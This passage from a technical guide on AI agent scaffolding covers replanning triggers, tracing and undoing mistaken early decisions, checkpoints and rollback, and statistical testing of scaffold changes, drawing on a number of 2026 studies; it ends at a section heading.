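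When a subgoal ends, the agent has a result to check and no half-finished work to throw away. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) had a model judge at this point whether the agent had achieved the subgoal, across 104 tasks on live websites. If the agent still failed after several attempts, it decided whether to keep the plan and continue from the last successful subgoal or write a new plan.

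One such round of replanning raised the share of subgoals completed and the share of tasks solved for all three models in the study. However, the agents were weakest at carrying out subgoals on the page, even when people had written the plan. A failed subgoal may mean only that the agent clicked the wrong button. If the scaffold treats every failure as evidence against the plan, the agent will rewrite sound plans. The scaffold should first check whether the action had the effect the agent intended.

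Replanning can also lose requirements. When GPT-5-nano wrote its plans in a formal planning language, the share of human-written steps with no counterpart in the plan rose from 2.2% to 14.5% after replanning. The agent may have already completed some of the missing steps. A scaffold can distinguish lost requirements from completed steps by comparing the new plan with both the user's request and the record of finished work.

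A more basic drawback of waiting for the end of a subgoal is that the subgoal may be long. Suppose the user mentions the forms just as the agent starts a 40-step subgoal of writing tests for B. An agent that reconsiders only between subgoals will write all the tests before it checks whether B can make the forms.

### Interrupting when an assumption fails

Ideally, an agent would reconsider only when doing so would change its plan. It can't know that in advance, but a failed assumption is a good sign. Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, tested this trigger in a cooking game for two players. The agent chooses a job that complements what its partner seems to be doing. If the partner is boiling rice, for instance, the agent might chop the meat. Code estimates the partner's job from its visible moves and interrupts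 the agent only under these conditions:

1. The partner's recent moves would have had a probability below 4% if it were doing the job the code had assumed.
2. The estimate of the partner's job had been stable for three updates.
3. The code had given that job a probability of at least 65%.
4. The agent is in the middle of a job of its own.
5. At least six steps have passed since the last interruption.

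The code tests the first condition before it uses the new moves to update its estimate. If it updated first, the estimate might already have changed to another job that explains the moves, and there would be no contradiction to detect.

Goel and colleagues compared this rule with four others, using GPT-4o as the planner. The table averages their results over two kitchen layouts and three groups of partners. In a third layout, every version scored close to zero.

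| When the scaffold interrupts the agent's job | Average reward | Interruptions per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Never (the agent replans only between jobs) | 639 | 0 |
| When the partner's moves contradict the estimate | 782 | 4 |
| Every ten steps | 788 | 51 |
| When the partner finishes a job or holds a relevant item | 745 | 107 |
| When a second model recommends it | 794 | 94 |

Interrupting on a contradiction got about as much reward as the rules that interrupted 12 to 25 times as often. This is a strong argument for using it where planning takes a lot of time or resources, but a weaker one where planning takes little, because the extra interruptions did not visibly lower the reward. For one group of partners in the open kitchen, interrupting every ten steps even scored much higher (515 against 337).

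The rewards also varied a lot between episodes. In a paired comparison with the version that never interrupted, the gain in reward was clearly above zero in only two of seven settings. The paper may also count only some of the interruptions. An episode lasts 2,400 steps, so interrupting every ten steps should produce up to 240, far more than the paper reports.

The paper also compares interrupting the planner with giving it information about its partner. Interrupting the planner without showing it the estimate of the partner's job helped more, averaging 724, compared with 639 for a version that showed the estimate but never interrupted. The agent often knew what its partner was doing but carried on with a job that no longer fitted.

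In one setting, changing the 4% threshold to 2% or 6% lowered the reward from 1,533 to 1,450 or 1,490, a small drop compared with the variation between episodes. The number of interruptions ranged from 0.8 to 5.6.

To use the same trigger, a coding agent would need to write down its plan's assumptions in a form that code can check. At step 6, the assumption would be that A can print the customers' names. The font error at step 12 contradicts it, so the scaffold would prompt the agent to reconsider. At step 64, the assumptions would be that B prints the names and that nobody needs forms. Clumsy table functions contradict neither, so the scaffold would not prompt the agent. It would if the plan had also assumed that the long table takes ten steps and the agent had already spent thirty on it.

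The method cannot detect when an assumption fails if nobody wrote it down. Goel and colleagues avoid this problem because their game has a short, fixed list of jobs, and they can calculate which moves each job makes likely. In a software project, the scaffold should also have the agent reconsider its plan at the end of each subgoal, in case something relevant has changed that no check covers.

### Comparing two accounts of the same situation

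Contradictions can also arise between two parts of an agent when a scaffold splits the work between a planner, which sets subgoals, and an actor, which carries them out. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, found that the two often interpret the environment differently. In one game of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the actor misjudged a box's position by one column. It then tried to follow the plan but pushed the box into a spot where it was permanently stuck.

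Actors were also bad at recognising that a subgoal was impossible. GPT-5.6-sol handed impossible subgoals back for replanning in 0.4% of cases, and in 94.5% when the researchers added the relevant facts about the situation. Irrelevant text of the same length had no effect. An instruction to "replan when the plan fails" would therefore do little for an actor that doesn't recognise the failure.

Consistent Plan-Act checks for such errors when the planner hands over to the actor or the actor reports back. The planner and actor each fill in the same short form about the same observation, without seeing each other's answers. Code compares the forms. If they conflict, the scaffold pauses all actions and shows both which entries differ. The two then discuss the conflict and may revise their answers, the subgoal or the next action. The game continues once they agree or reach the message limit.

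With GPT-5.6-sol as planner and the weaker GPT-5.6-terra as actor, this raised success from 38.6% to 54.4% on MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. In Sokoban, it improved on an ordinary planner and actor by 3.7 to 11.5 percentage points across four pairs of models. Showing the conflict to both the planner and the actor was important. For the same GPT pair in Sokoban, the full method resolved 98.0% of disagreements, compared with 37.7% when only the actor could revise its view.

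The paper reports that 85% of failed runs contained at least one disagreement, but this figure alone is weak evidence of what caused the failures. With GPT-5.6-sol in both roles, 41.6% of handovers produced a disagreement. If handovers were independent, 88% of runs with only four handovers would contain at least one disagreement, whether or not they failed. The experiments in which the researchers supplied facts or resolved conflicts are much better evidence of the cause.

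The benefit to a coding agent is uncertain. When the researchers replaced the screenshots with text, the rate of disagreement for GPT-5.6-sol fell from 41.6% to 2.5%, so most of its conflicts came from misreading images. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop tasks, the method added less than one percentage point to the average score. Agreement also doesn't prove correctness, since both sides can make the same mistake. If running a test or reading the files can settle the question, the scaffold should do that instead of getting a second opinion.

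### A minimum time between changes

A good trigger can still fire several times in a row, especially while something is going wrong. *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (Liu, You and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in robots, which have to wait while the model plans. In a simulated navigation task, the baseline robot always reached its goal, but 85.5% of its planning calls missed a 2.5-second deadline. The history it had to read grew longer with every call.

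The BRACE controller lets the robot replan only if there is a trigger, at least δ steps have passed since the last planning call, and at least ω steps have passed since the plan last changed. With ω = 10, the plan can change at most ten times in 100 steps. BRACE can lift these limits after repeated failures. It also shortens the planner's input. The shorter input reduced missed deadlines to 4.7%, so this improvement doesn't show that the waiting periods work.

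A waiting period would stop an agent from swapping libraries every few steps. It would not prevent the return to A at step 64, because the agent had adopted B 46 steps earlier. The waiting period also needs the exception for failures. Without it, an agent with a ten-step waiting period would have had to keep working with B until the period ended, even if B did not run.

### How much better the alternative must look

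When the agent reconsiders, a poor comparison can still overturn a good decision. Suppose two libraries are equally good, and each time the agent compares them, its estimate of the difference has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation *s*. If it always picks the library that looks better, it switches half the time, or about 10 times in 20 decisions. If it switches only when the other library leads by at least 2*s*, the chance of switching falls to 2.3% per decision, or an average of about 0.5 switches in 20 decisions.

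The same margin delays switches that would be worthwhile. If the other library is truly better by *d* and the margin is *m*, the chance of switching at any one decision is

*P* = 1 − Φ((*m* − *d*)/*s*)

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. The expected wait is 1/*P* decisions. For *d* = *s*, it rises from about 1.2 decisions without a margin to 6.3 with a margin of 2*s*.

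But after finding the better library, an agent without a margin goes back to the worse one at 16% of its decisions, compared with 0.1% for an agent with the margin. Over 20 decisions, starting from the worse library, the agent without a margin chooses the better one 16.8 times on average and switches 5.9 times. With the margin, it chooses the better one 14.8 times and switches once. The margin is therefore better overall if each switch loses more than about 0.4 times what the better library gains per decision. Replacing a PDF library would easily exceed that threshold, because it means rewriting the export code, the tests and the installation script.

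The margin rarely delays a switch when the difference is large. If the other library is better by 4*s*, the agent still switches at the first opportunity 98% of the time. An agent whose reports print without the customers' names would be in that position, so the margin would hardly have delayed its switch from A to B.

A language model doesn't give a score with a known error, but a scaffold can approximate the margin. It can ask the model for the comparison ten times and switch only if at least nine answers favour the alternative. An alternative equal to the current plan would pass this test 1% of the time. One that each answer has an 84% chance of favouring, as in the example with *d* = *s*, would pass 51% of the time.

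This works only to the extent that the errors are independent. A model that overrates A because most projects use it may do so in all ten answers. Asking again won't help in that case, but running `make sample-report` with A would.

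## Finding and repairing a mistaken early decision

An agent can reconsider its plan at the right times and still miss a mistake it made near the start. By then, its plan, search results and finished tasks may all be based on that mistake, so they seem to support it.

### How a wrong diagnosis comes to look confirmed

ZooKeeper is a program that keeps shared data identical across a group of servers. In one real fault, after a restart, one server had a change that the others had never received. The main cause was in the shutdown code, although leader election, in which the servers choose one of themselves to coordinate the rest, comes up repeatedly in the bug report. A server that left the group kept an out-of-date copy of its data in memory, which hid the extra change already in its log on disk.

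Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DistDebug-Bench*, gave coding agents this report and 119 others from large distributed systems. On the ZooKeeper fault, agents often limited their search to the directory that contains the election code. The shutdown function is in a different directory, so no search there could find it, and the agents arrived at a coherent but wrong diagnosis. Such a run might go like this:

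1. The agent reads the report and concludes that the election code compares the servers' data wrongly.
2. It writes a plan with three items: find the election code, find the comparison, correct it.
3. It searches the election directory, and every result is about elections.
4. It finds a comparison that looks odd, changes it, and marks all three items completed.

After compaction, the agent sees three completed items about elections and no sign that the diagnosis was a guess. Yet nothing it did tested the diagnosis. A result should change the agent's confidence only as far as

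odds after = odds before × P(result | diagnosis right) / P(result | diagnosis wrong)

A search of the election directory returns election code whether or not the diagnosis is right, so the likelihood ratio is 1. An agent that was 60% confident before the search should still be 60% confident. In this case the agent could find part of the answer, because the benchmark also labels a function in that directory as faulty.

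In 26 of the 124 runs that Jiang and colleagues examined, the agent's final diagnosis pointed to files other than the first two source files it had opened. Nine of those runs succeeded (35%), compared with 71 of the other 98 (72%). Agents have to look further mainly when the bug report offers poor clues, so this gap doesn't show that they should stick to their first idea. Poor clues are a problem even for a current model. Among reports without a useful error trace, GPT-6 Astra found 94.8% of the faulty code when the report named the right function and 65.6% when it named no relevant code.

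An early error can also stay invisible for a long time. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,184 failed command-line runs by 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Half the runs had made their decisive error by step 7, and by about step 12 had reached the point after which the agent never recovered. The first visible sign typically came around step 16. In one run, a command to change directory failed silently at step 2, so the agent built an entire website in the wrong place and saw its first error message at step 23.

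The most common cause, at 30.7%, was a false premise, meaning an untested assumption about the task or the environment. The most wasteful reaction was to notice that something was wrong and repair the wrong thing. This happened in 24% of the failed runs but accounted for 39% of all the steps agents took after the point of no return.

In 71% of the successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one error, usually within about five steps. But a scaffold can't rely on a second model to spot the errors that the agent doesn't recover from. When Zhao and colleagues had a second model read the runs as they unfolded, it flagged 18.2% of those that could no longer succeed, or 28.8% if it also knew the task's requirements.

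After a failure, developers can test a suspected step by replacing it and running the agent forward from there. If the corrected run succeeds, the step probably contributed to the failure, though other steps may have too. The annotators for *TrajAudit* (2026) used this test on failed coding runs. Their guidelines include the example of an agent that, at step 1, misreads a bug report as a request for a new function, so all its later work serves the wrong goal.

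### Why early agreement is not an error

Mehta and Datta looked for signs of early commitment inside the model. They ran Llama-3.1-70B ten times on each of 100 questions that it had to answer by searching Wikipedia. At the end of each step they recorded the model's hidden state, a long list of numbers that the model computes while processing the text. For each question they then calculated

similarity at step *s* = average of cos(*h*ᵢ, *h*ⱼ) over all pairs of runs

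where *h*ᵢ is the hidden state of run *i* at that step, and the cosine is 1 when two states point in the same direction.

The more similar the runs were at step 4, the less they differed in length (*r* = −0.35). Length varied 4.1 times as much for the quarter of questions with the least similar states as for the quarter with the most similar. Two other models and a second set of questions showed the same pattern.

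However, the researchers found that much of this could be explained more simply, because runs that retrieve similar documents have similar hidden states and also behave similarly. The similarity of the retrieved text predicted the variation in length better than the hidden states did (*r* = −0.63), and once the researchers controlled for it, the hidden states added no detectable predictive power. On hard questions the relationship disappeared (*r* = −0.02).

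The measure also can't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Average similarity was 0.90 for questions that the agent nearly always got right and 0.93 for those on which it mostly gave the same wrong answer, a difference that may be due to chance. If ten runs all read the deciding document at step 2, they should agree by step 4. An agent commits prematurely only if it settles on an answer before it has seen or used evidence that would have changed that answer, and agreement between runs doesn't show whether such evidence exists.

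The hidden states can help decide where to spend effort. A monitor given three partial runs could distinguish questions with stable behaviour from those with variable behaviour with a score of 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This requires running the start of each task three times. Telling the agent at step 3 to commit to a strategy made its behaviour 28% less variable than adding irrelevant text of the same length did. Accuracy did not improve, at 90.8% with the instruction and 92.3% for the ordinary agent.

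### Tracing what rests on a decision

In the 1970s, programmers worked on repairing mistaken assumptions. Richard Stallman and Gerald Sussman described a circuit-analysis program in 1977 that kept track of the assumptions behind its conclusions. When it found a contradiction, it could go back to an assumption responsible for it instead of undoing its latest choice. Jon Doyle's truth maintenance system (1979) stored a justification for each belief. If a belief lost its last justification, the system withdrew it, along with any beliefs that had no other support. A later design by Johan de Kleer could keep several sets of assumptions side by side. *PACMI* (2026) explains this design and applies the same idea to agents' memories.

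Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPREWIND*, use dependency records in agents that search the web and write reports. Their addition is to estimate the risk of a decision before the agent makes it:

1. The scaffold keeps a graph of sources, evidence, claims, hypotheses, assumptions, plan steps and draft passages, with links such as "supports", "contradicts" and "depends on".
2. When the agent is about to accept a conclusion, a separate model predicts how this would change the graph. It may not alter sources or evidence.
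3. The scaffold calculates a risk score from the prediction.
4. If the risk is above 0.35, or the evidence for and against the claim is nearly balanced, the scaffold blocks the decision. The agent can then gather more evidence or reword the claim.
5. After the agent has committed itself, code checks new evidence. It starts a repair if a reliable source strongly contradicts the claim and the calculated confidence in the claim has fallen below one half.
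6. The repair withdraws the decision and any reasons that served only that decision. It marks dependent plan steps and draft passages as stale, and keeps everything that has independent support.

The risk score is

risk = ⅓(κ + λ + γ) · (1 − *TC*)

Here κ measures how much the decision narrows the choice between hypotheses, λ is the share of the evidence that contradicts the claim, and γ is the effort of undoing the decision, which grows with the number of dependent items. *TC* is the estimated chance that later research would expose a mistake.

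Planning a good test makes it safer to commit early. Suppose the ZooKeeper diagnosis has κ = 0.7, λ = 0.2 and five dependent items, which give γ = 0.75 with the paper's settings. The average of the three values is 0.55. If the plan includes a test with a 50% chance of exposing a wrong diagnosis, the risk is 0.275 and the agent may go ahead. If that chance is 20%, the risk is 0.44 and the agent has to wait.

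Such a test could clear the in-memory copy at shutdown, leave the election code unchanged, and check whether the servers still end up with different data. If the data now matches, the election diagnosis has failed. The scaffold then withdraws the diagnosis, along with the restriction to the election directory and the change to the comparison. It keeps the script that reproduces the fault, because the script depends only on the bug report.

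The agent can then search the whole server and find the shutdown function. Developers had made servers keep the copy to shorten the interruptions to service during elections, so clearing it would undo a sound decision. Updating the copy to match the log would repair the fault and keep the interruptions short. The agent then runs the script again and uses the new diagnosis to recheck the election code, including the second labelled function.

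### What blocking and undoing achieved

Abaskohi and colleagues added DeepRewind to Open Deep Research, an open-source research agent, and compared it with the original on two benchmarks of 100 tasks each. Across four models, DeepRewind on average raised the share of expected findings that appeared in the reports by 3.6 percentage points and the share of reported findings that were correct by 3.1 points. The agent took 14% longer with DeepRewind. The table shows how much each part of DeepRewind contributed with GPT-4o.

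| Version | Expected findings, DRBench | Expected findings, LiveDRBench | Accepted decisions that later evidence contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 16.2% | 13.8% | 31.7% |
| Undoing only | 17.8% | 15.4% | 31.2% |
| Blocking only | 19.0% | 16.5% | 14.5% |
| Both | 19.6% | 17.1% | 13.1% |

Blocking risky decisions helped more than undoing them afterwards. The last column overstates the benefit of blocking because it doesn't count sound decisions that the scaffold delayed. The shares of expected findings support the same ranking, and they are a fairer test because an agent that waits too long will miss some findings.

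Listing alternatives before choosing one, a much simpler change that needs no graph, achieved part of the improvement. When the original agent began from the most plausible of five competing answers instead of a single proposed one, contradicted decisions fell from 31.7% to 24.0%, and its share of expected findings on DRBench rose to 17.5%.

DeepRewind's repairs depend on complete records. Abaskohi and colleagues found stale items that survived because the graph lacked a link. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) also applies truth maintenance to agents, and there a model has to extract the justifications from conversation while seeing only part of the memory. If twelve items depend on a decision and a model finds each link with 95% probability, it has only a 54% chance of finding all twelve.

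*Grounded Continuation* (2026) reports that looking up recorded links takes under a microsecond in conversations of up to 2,000 turns, and that its method finds every affected item if the links are correct. In a software project, many of the links can come from build tools, which already record which files depend on which.

### Restoring the environment and keeping the lesson

When an agent withdraws a claim, the actions it took because of that claim remain in effect. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can undo them by saving a checkpoint of both the environment and the agent's history before each action. The same model, acting as a reviewer, examines the run when the agent asks for a rollback or after a set number of steps. If the reviewer approves a rollback, a selector finds the stretch of the run where things went wrong and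 picks the latest checkpoint in it that doesn't contain the cause of the failure, to keep as much good work as possible.

The scaffold restores this checkpoint but keeps a short reflection memory, which it stores separately. The memory describes how the environment works, what earlier attempts achieved and why the last one failed. It leaves out the agent's current situation, since a statement like "I am holding the bottle" would be false after the rollback.

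In one household game, the agent had to put a soap bottle on the toilet but put a spray bottle there. The rollback returned it to the moment before it picked up the spray bottle. It still knew what was in the cabinets it had searched, so it went to the countertop instead and found the soap bottle.

The table shows how the two parts performed on ScienceWorld with DeepSeek-V3.

| Version | Tasks solved |
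|---|---|
| No recovery method | 67.9% |
| Written lesson only | 70.5% |
| Rollback only | 69.4% |
| Both | 76.8% |

Either part alone added less than three points, but together they added nearly nine. The timing of reviews also seems to matter, since the full system solved only 69.0% with a fixed review interval, even though it rolled back more often. But when only the schedule could start a review, the fixed interval did better than the adaptive one (74.5% against 72.3%), so some of these differences may be chance. The overall result is more reliable, since the full system had the highest success rate in eight of nine comparisons across three benchmarks and three models.

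A rollback to the right point can still fail if the agent keeps a false lesson in memory. In another game, the agent had to clean a cloth but picked up a hand towel first. It could hold only one thing, so every attempt to take the cloth produced the message "Nothing happens." The reviewer never identified the full hand as the cause, and the memory came to describe the cloth as impossible to pick up. Six of the nine rollbacks returned to a point where the agent was already holding the towel. One went back to the beginning, but the agent picked up the towel again, its memory still discouraged it from trying the cloth, and it ran out of steps.

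### A clean history of a world that still contains the error

Some scaffolds remove errors from an agent's history so they don't mislead it. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the error's effects remain. They paused agents in 319 situations where the agent had entered a wrong value, such as the wrong venue in a weekly plan. They left that value in place, edited the history in several ways, and had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue. Their score was the share of the next two or three incorrect or missing entries that ended up correct.

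| Agent's history | Correct entries |
|---|---|
| Unedited, with the error | 50.1% |
| Error kept, plus a note without information | 50.6% |
| Error kept, plus a truthful note with the correct value | 65.8% |
| Error replaced by a false record that the agent had entered the correct value | 43.7% |

The cleaned history did worst even though it showed the agent the right answer. This is probably partly because the agent treated that entry as finished, but most of the loss was on other entries, which this doesn't explain. The comparison with the truthful note doesn't isolate the effect of honesty, because the note also came as a user message and made clear that work remained. About three quarters of the note's benefit was on the entry it named.

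In a second experiment, the researchers froze agents just after they had changed a database in a set of simulated apps. The researchers varied whether the database actually contained the change and whether the history reported it as a success. The table shows the share of tasks that the two models went on to complete.

| Database | History reports success | History reports failure |
|---|---|---|
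| Change present | 49% | 38% |
| Change absent | 28% | 45% |

The agents did better when the history matched the database. A scaffold that restores the database but leaves the old success message in the history creates the worst combination in the table. The opposite mismatch, where the change succeeded but the history reports failure, causes duplicates. When the change was a new database entry, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote it again in 51% of runs after a false failure message, compared with 4% after a correct success message. The wording of the messages may explain part of this difference, because only the failure message explicitly stated that no data had changed.

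Restoring an agent's record and restoring its environment are separate operations, and the scaffold has to keep the two consistent. If it resets the environment, it should remove messages that describe the old state and describe the lesson as a past event, such as "In an attempt since undone, library A failed on the Cyrillic font." If it can't reset the environment, it should leave the error in the record and add a correction.

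### Actions that cannot be undone

Restoring a checkpoint cannot undo the effects of an email that someone has read, a password that has leaked, or a package that other people have installed, and it cannot recover a file whose only copy was deleted. A refund or an apology may limit the damage, but it is a new action, and the history should record both the original action and the remedy.

Checkpoints can also cover less than they appear to. Saving the project's files doesn't save the state of a running program or a remote database. Pakhomov and colleagues restored both the database and the history, but not the variables in the agent's Python session. A scaffold should therefore list what its checkpoints include and require a check or a person's approval before any irreversible action that affects anything not on the list.

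### Four precautions and what they cost

An agent should delay a decision that would be costly to undo if useful evidence is close at hand. Suppose the decision is wrong with probability *p*, waiting would reveal this with probability *q*, undoing it later would waste *L* steps, and waiting takes *d* steps. Waiting is worthwhile if

*pqL* > *d*

With *p* = 0.2, *q* = 0.9 and *L* = 30, waiting is worthwhile for up to five steps, which is more than enough time for the agent to print the sample report before writing the export code for library A. If undoing the choice took only three steps, the agent should decide at once. Waiting delays the work, and extra evidence can mislead. *Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that look for the root causes of service failures. In some cases, an agent received the correct diagnosis from a tool, then overruled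 it after consulting more evidence. An agent should therefore wait for a specific result that could settle the question.

Before a commitment that would be hard to undo, the scaffold should save a checkpoint of the files, data and history together. This takes seconds for a small project, but copying a large database may take much longer. Rolling back is the greater loss because it can discard sound work. If an agent has taken 40 steps since the checkpoint and only 12 depend on the mistake, a full rollback discards 28 sound steps. Undoing only the dependent steps keeps those 28 but may miss a dependency, so the scaffold should run all the closing tests afterwards.

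The agent should also label the assumptions in its plan and list the items that depend on them: "Assumed, not tested: the election code is at fault. Items 1 to 3 depend on this." These notes add tokens to every later input and have to be kept current. But after compaction, the agent can still see that the diagnosis was a guess and which items to recheck if it was wrong.

Finally, it should test the assumption with the most dependents first, unless another is much more doubtful or much easier to test. One can rank assumptions by the expected saving per step of testing, *pD*/*c*, where *p* is the chance that the assumption is false, *D* the number of dependent steps that would be wasted, and *c* the number of steps the test takes. With invented numbers for the library example at step 6:

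| Assumption | *p* | *D* | *c* | *pD*/*c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library A can print the Cyrillic names | 0.2 | 50 | 1 | 10 |
| The installation script will run on the user's computer | 0.3 | 5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| The user will not need forms | 0.1 | 50 | 10 | 0.5 |

The agent should print the sample report first. It can send the question about forms and keep working, because stopping to wait for a reply would take more steps than asking is expected to save. Testing also takes steps, and a weak test may give the agent false confidence.

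## Testing the remedies, alone and together

Whoever builds a scaffold has to find out whether a remedy pays with their own model and tasks. The basic test compares runs with and without it:

1. Choose the tasks, and decide in advance what result would justify keeping the remedy.
2. Change nothing else. Both versions get the same model, tools, context window and step limit.
3. Run each task several times with each version, alternating between them, so that an outage or a silent model update affects both.
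4. Record success, cost, needless reversals, and justified corrections that the scaffold refused.
5. Check the logs to see whether the remedy did anything. A gate that never fired can't have caused a difference.

*Cortex* (Giampieri, 2026) automates much of this testing for the instruction files that developers write for Claude Code. The tool alternates runs with and without a new instruction, and keeps the instruction only if it reached the agent's input and helped.

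It is hard to change only one thing in a test. Jung and Son (2026), in *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?*, added a reflection component to a program that plays Battleship. Its win rate fell from 74.1% to 57.4% even with the component switched off, perhaps because adding it also changed the rules for how many questions the player could ask.

An average can also hide worse results on particular tasks. In *Trace-to-Architecture* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a revised scaffold raised the number of completed household tasks from 85 to 98 out of 120. But it failed 17 tasks that the original had completed, and it completed only 7 tasks with two objects, down from 17. The developers found the fault only because they compared the versions task by task.

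### The four outcomes

When an agent considers changing a decision, the decision is either sound or mistaken, and the agent either keeps it or reopens it. The table shows invented numbers for 100 such cases, 80 with a sound decision and 20 with a mistaken one. The remedy is a gate that almost never lets the agent reopen a decision.

| | Kept | Reopened |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound decision** | Rightly kept: 56 without the gate, 78 with it | Needless reversal: 24 without, 2 with |
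| **Mistaken decision** | Lock-in: 6 without, 18 with | Justified correction: 14 without, 2 with |

The gate more than doubles the total loss, from 252 steps to 546, under the earlier assumption that a needless reversal loses 3 steps and lock-in loses 30. It does so even though it prevents 22 of the 24 needless reversals (first row) and raises the number of right outcomes from 70 to 80. Right outcomes increase because sound decisions are much more common than unsound ones.

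A benchmark like CAVE-Bench, in which every accusation is false, fills only the first row. Testing a remedy only on failed runs has the opposite fault. Restarting a failed run can only help, but the scaffold can't identify failing runs in advance. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) estimates that restarting every run at step 10 would lower the success rate by 7 percentage points, because it throws away runs that would have succeeded.

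The lock-in cell also includes two kinds of failure, one where the agent tries to correct the mistake but the scaffold blocks the correction, and one where the agent never tries. A tester should count them separately, because a looser gate helps only with the first.

### Tasks that start with a mistake

Ordinary tasks may contain too few mistaken decisions to fill the second row. The tester can add some by starting agents from a state that contains a mistake. In the library example, the tester would save the files, history and task list at step 6, just after the agent has chosen library A, and make two copies. The customer data include Cyrillic names in the first copy, which makes A a mistake, and only Latin-script names in the second, where A is fine. Both copies contain a colleague's remark that most people prefer B, which gives the agent a poor reason to switch. A good remedy lets the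 agent replace A in the first copy and helps it keep A in the second.

*ParaRecover* (2026) creates test cases by inserting 14 types of error into correct runs. In its harder cases, an early error has already affected several later rounds. *Lost in Recovery* (2026), which tests agents that operate computers, pairs each error state with a target state that the agent can reach from there. Otherwise, an agent might fail only because the task had become impossible.

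Researchers can test every version of the scaffold from the same saved state, so that differences earlier in the run can't affect the comparison. *TraceGraph* (2026) saves the files and the conversation when a detector signals trouble, then continues from that point in three ways: with no change, with more randomness in the model's choices, or with a note about the evidence so far.

A seeded mistake should resemble the ones agents make. According to *Executable Prefix Values*, the decisive step is usually where the agent adopts a wrong diagnosis, often while doing something that looks harmless. In one run on a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib, a search at step 6 led the agent to the wrong class, and its estimated chance of success fell from 9 in 32 to zero. Testers shouldn't rely on a model to label such steps, because GPT-6 judges marked a decisive error in eight of ten runs that had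 succeeded.

An agent may notice inserted errors more easily than its own, because it did not reach them through its own reasoning. Tests could therefore also include some real runs, paused soon after the agent made a mistake.

### Following a plan without getting anywhere

*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) shows that whether an agent keeps its commitments can be a poor measure of a commitment device. In the paper's system, a language model proposes goals and hypotheses about puzzle games from the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. Code checks the hypotheses against what happens in the game, turns them into a plan, and keeps the plan in a commitment store that the agent consults when it acts.

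In one condition, Arjmandi removed the store. This left the agent with no plan against which to measure abandonment, so the code still computed the plan that the complete system would have adopted, without showing it to the agent. A step counted as abandonment if the agent neither took the planned action nor acted on the planned target. The abandonment rate was 0.00 with the store and 1.00 without it.

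None of the 52 runs completed a level in any condition. The agent with the store followed its plans perfectly but got no further than the agent without it.

The comparison also comes from only one game, with three runs per condition. One of the three runs without the store had no plan to compare against, so the figure of 1.00 rests on two runs. The agent without the store never saw the plan used in the comparison, so it could have followed that plan only by coincidence. The experiment shows that the store controlled what the agent did, but not that an agent without one keeps changing its plans. Because no run completed a level, the experiment also can't show whether the plans were any good. Testers should record how closely an agent follows its plan, but only to help explain its success or failure.

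### Why 10 out of 20 against 14 out of 20 is weak evidence

In the robot experiment described earlier, GPT-OSS-120B succeeded in 10 of 20 trials with a stored plan and 14 of 20 with an enforced one. If enforcement made no difference, chance would produce a gap of at least four successes about a third of the time (*p* = 0.33, Fisher's exact test).

Paired testing makes better use of the same number of runs. Both versions attempt the same tasks, and the tester looks only at tasks that one version solved and the other did not. This removes the variation that comes from some tasks being harder than others. If the remedy makes no difference, each of these tasks is equally likely to favour either version, like a coin toss. If *b* tasks favour the remedy and a smaller number *c* favour the version without it, McNemar's test in its exact form gives

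*p* = 2 · Σ C(*b* + *c*, *k*) / 2^(*b* + *c*), summed over *k* from *b* to *b* + *c*

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. Several patterns produce totals of 14 and 10:

| Solved only with the remedy | Solved only without it | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.219 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.289 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.454 |

Even in the best case, *p* stays above the usual threshold of 0.05. A result below that would require six tasks in favour of the remedy and none against it (*p* = 0.031).

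In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted the same 15 customer-service tasks with four scaffolds and solved 11 with the best and 8 with the worst. It solved four tasks with only the better of these two scaffolds and one with only the worse, so the difference is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.375). Repeating a single combination of model and scaffold changed the result of two tasks, nearly as many as the three-task gap between the scaffolds. The same scaffold came last with all three models in the study, which is stronger evidence of a real difference.

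If the two versions attempt different tasks, a tester needs about 93 tasks for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement in success rate from 50% to 70%. If both versions attempt the same tasks, about 57 are enough when the remedy turns 25% of them from failure to success and 5% from success to failure. The tester needs more tasks if both percentages are higher and the net improvement is still 20 points.

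Running each task several times also helps, because it reduces the effect of luck on the results. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) separates variation between attempts at the same task from variation between tasks. Three attempts at each of 20 tasks provide less information than one attempt at each of 60, since the agent may succeed at the same few tasks every time. The tester should calculate each task's success rate with each version, then average the differences across tasks.

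Detecting small improvements takes many runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that each agent needs about nine runs of the whole benchmark to detect a gain of 2 percentage points, and 36 to detect a gain of 1 point. Testing the same version twice is also useful, because it shows how far the scores differ. When Giampieri did this, they differed by 3.3 points.

A result from a small number of runs can reverse when more are added. After 18 games in each condition, Jung and Son's Battleship player had won 11 when a language model could revise its strategy and 9 when it couldn't. After 54 games in each, it had won 29 with the revisions and 31 without them.

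### When remedies interfere

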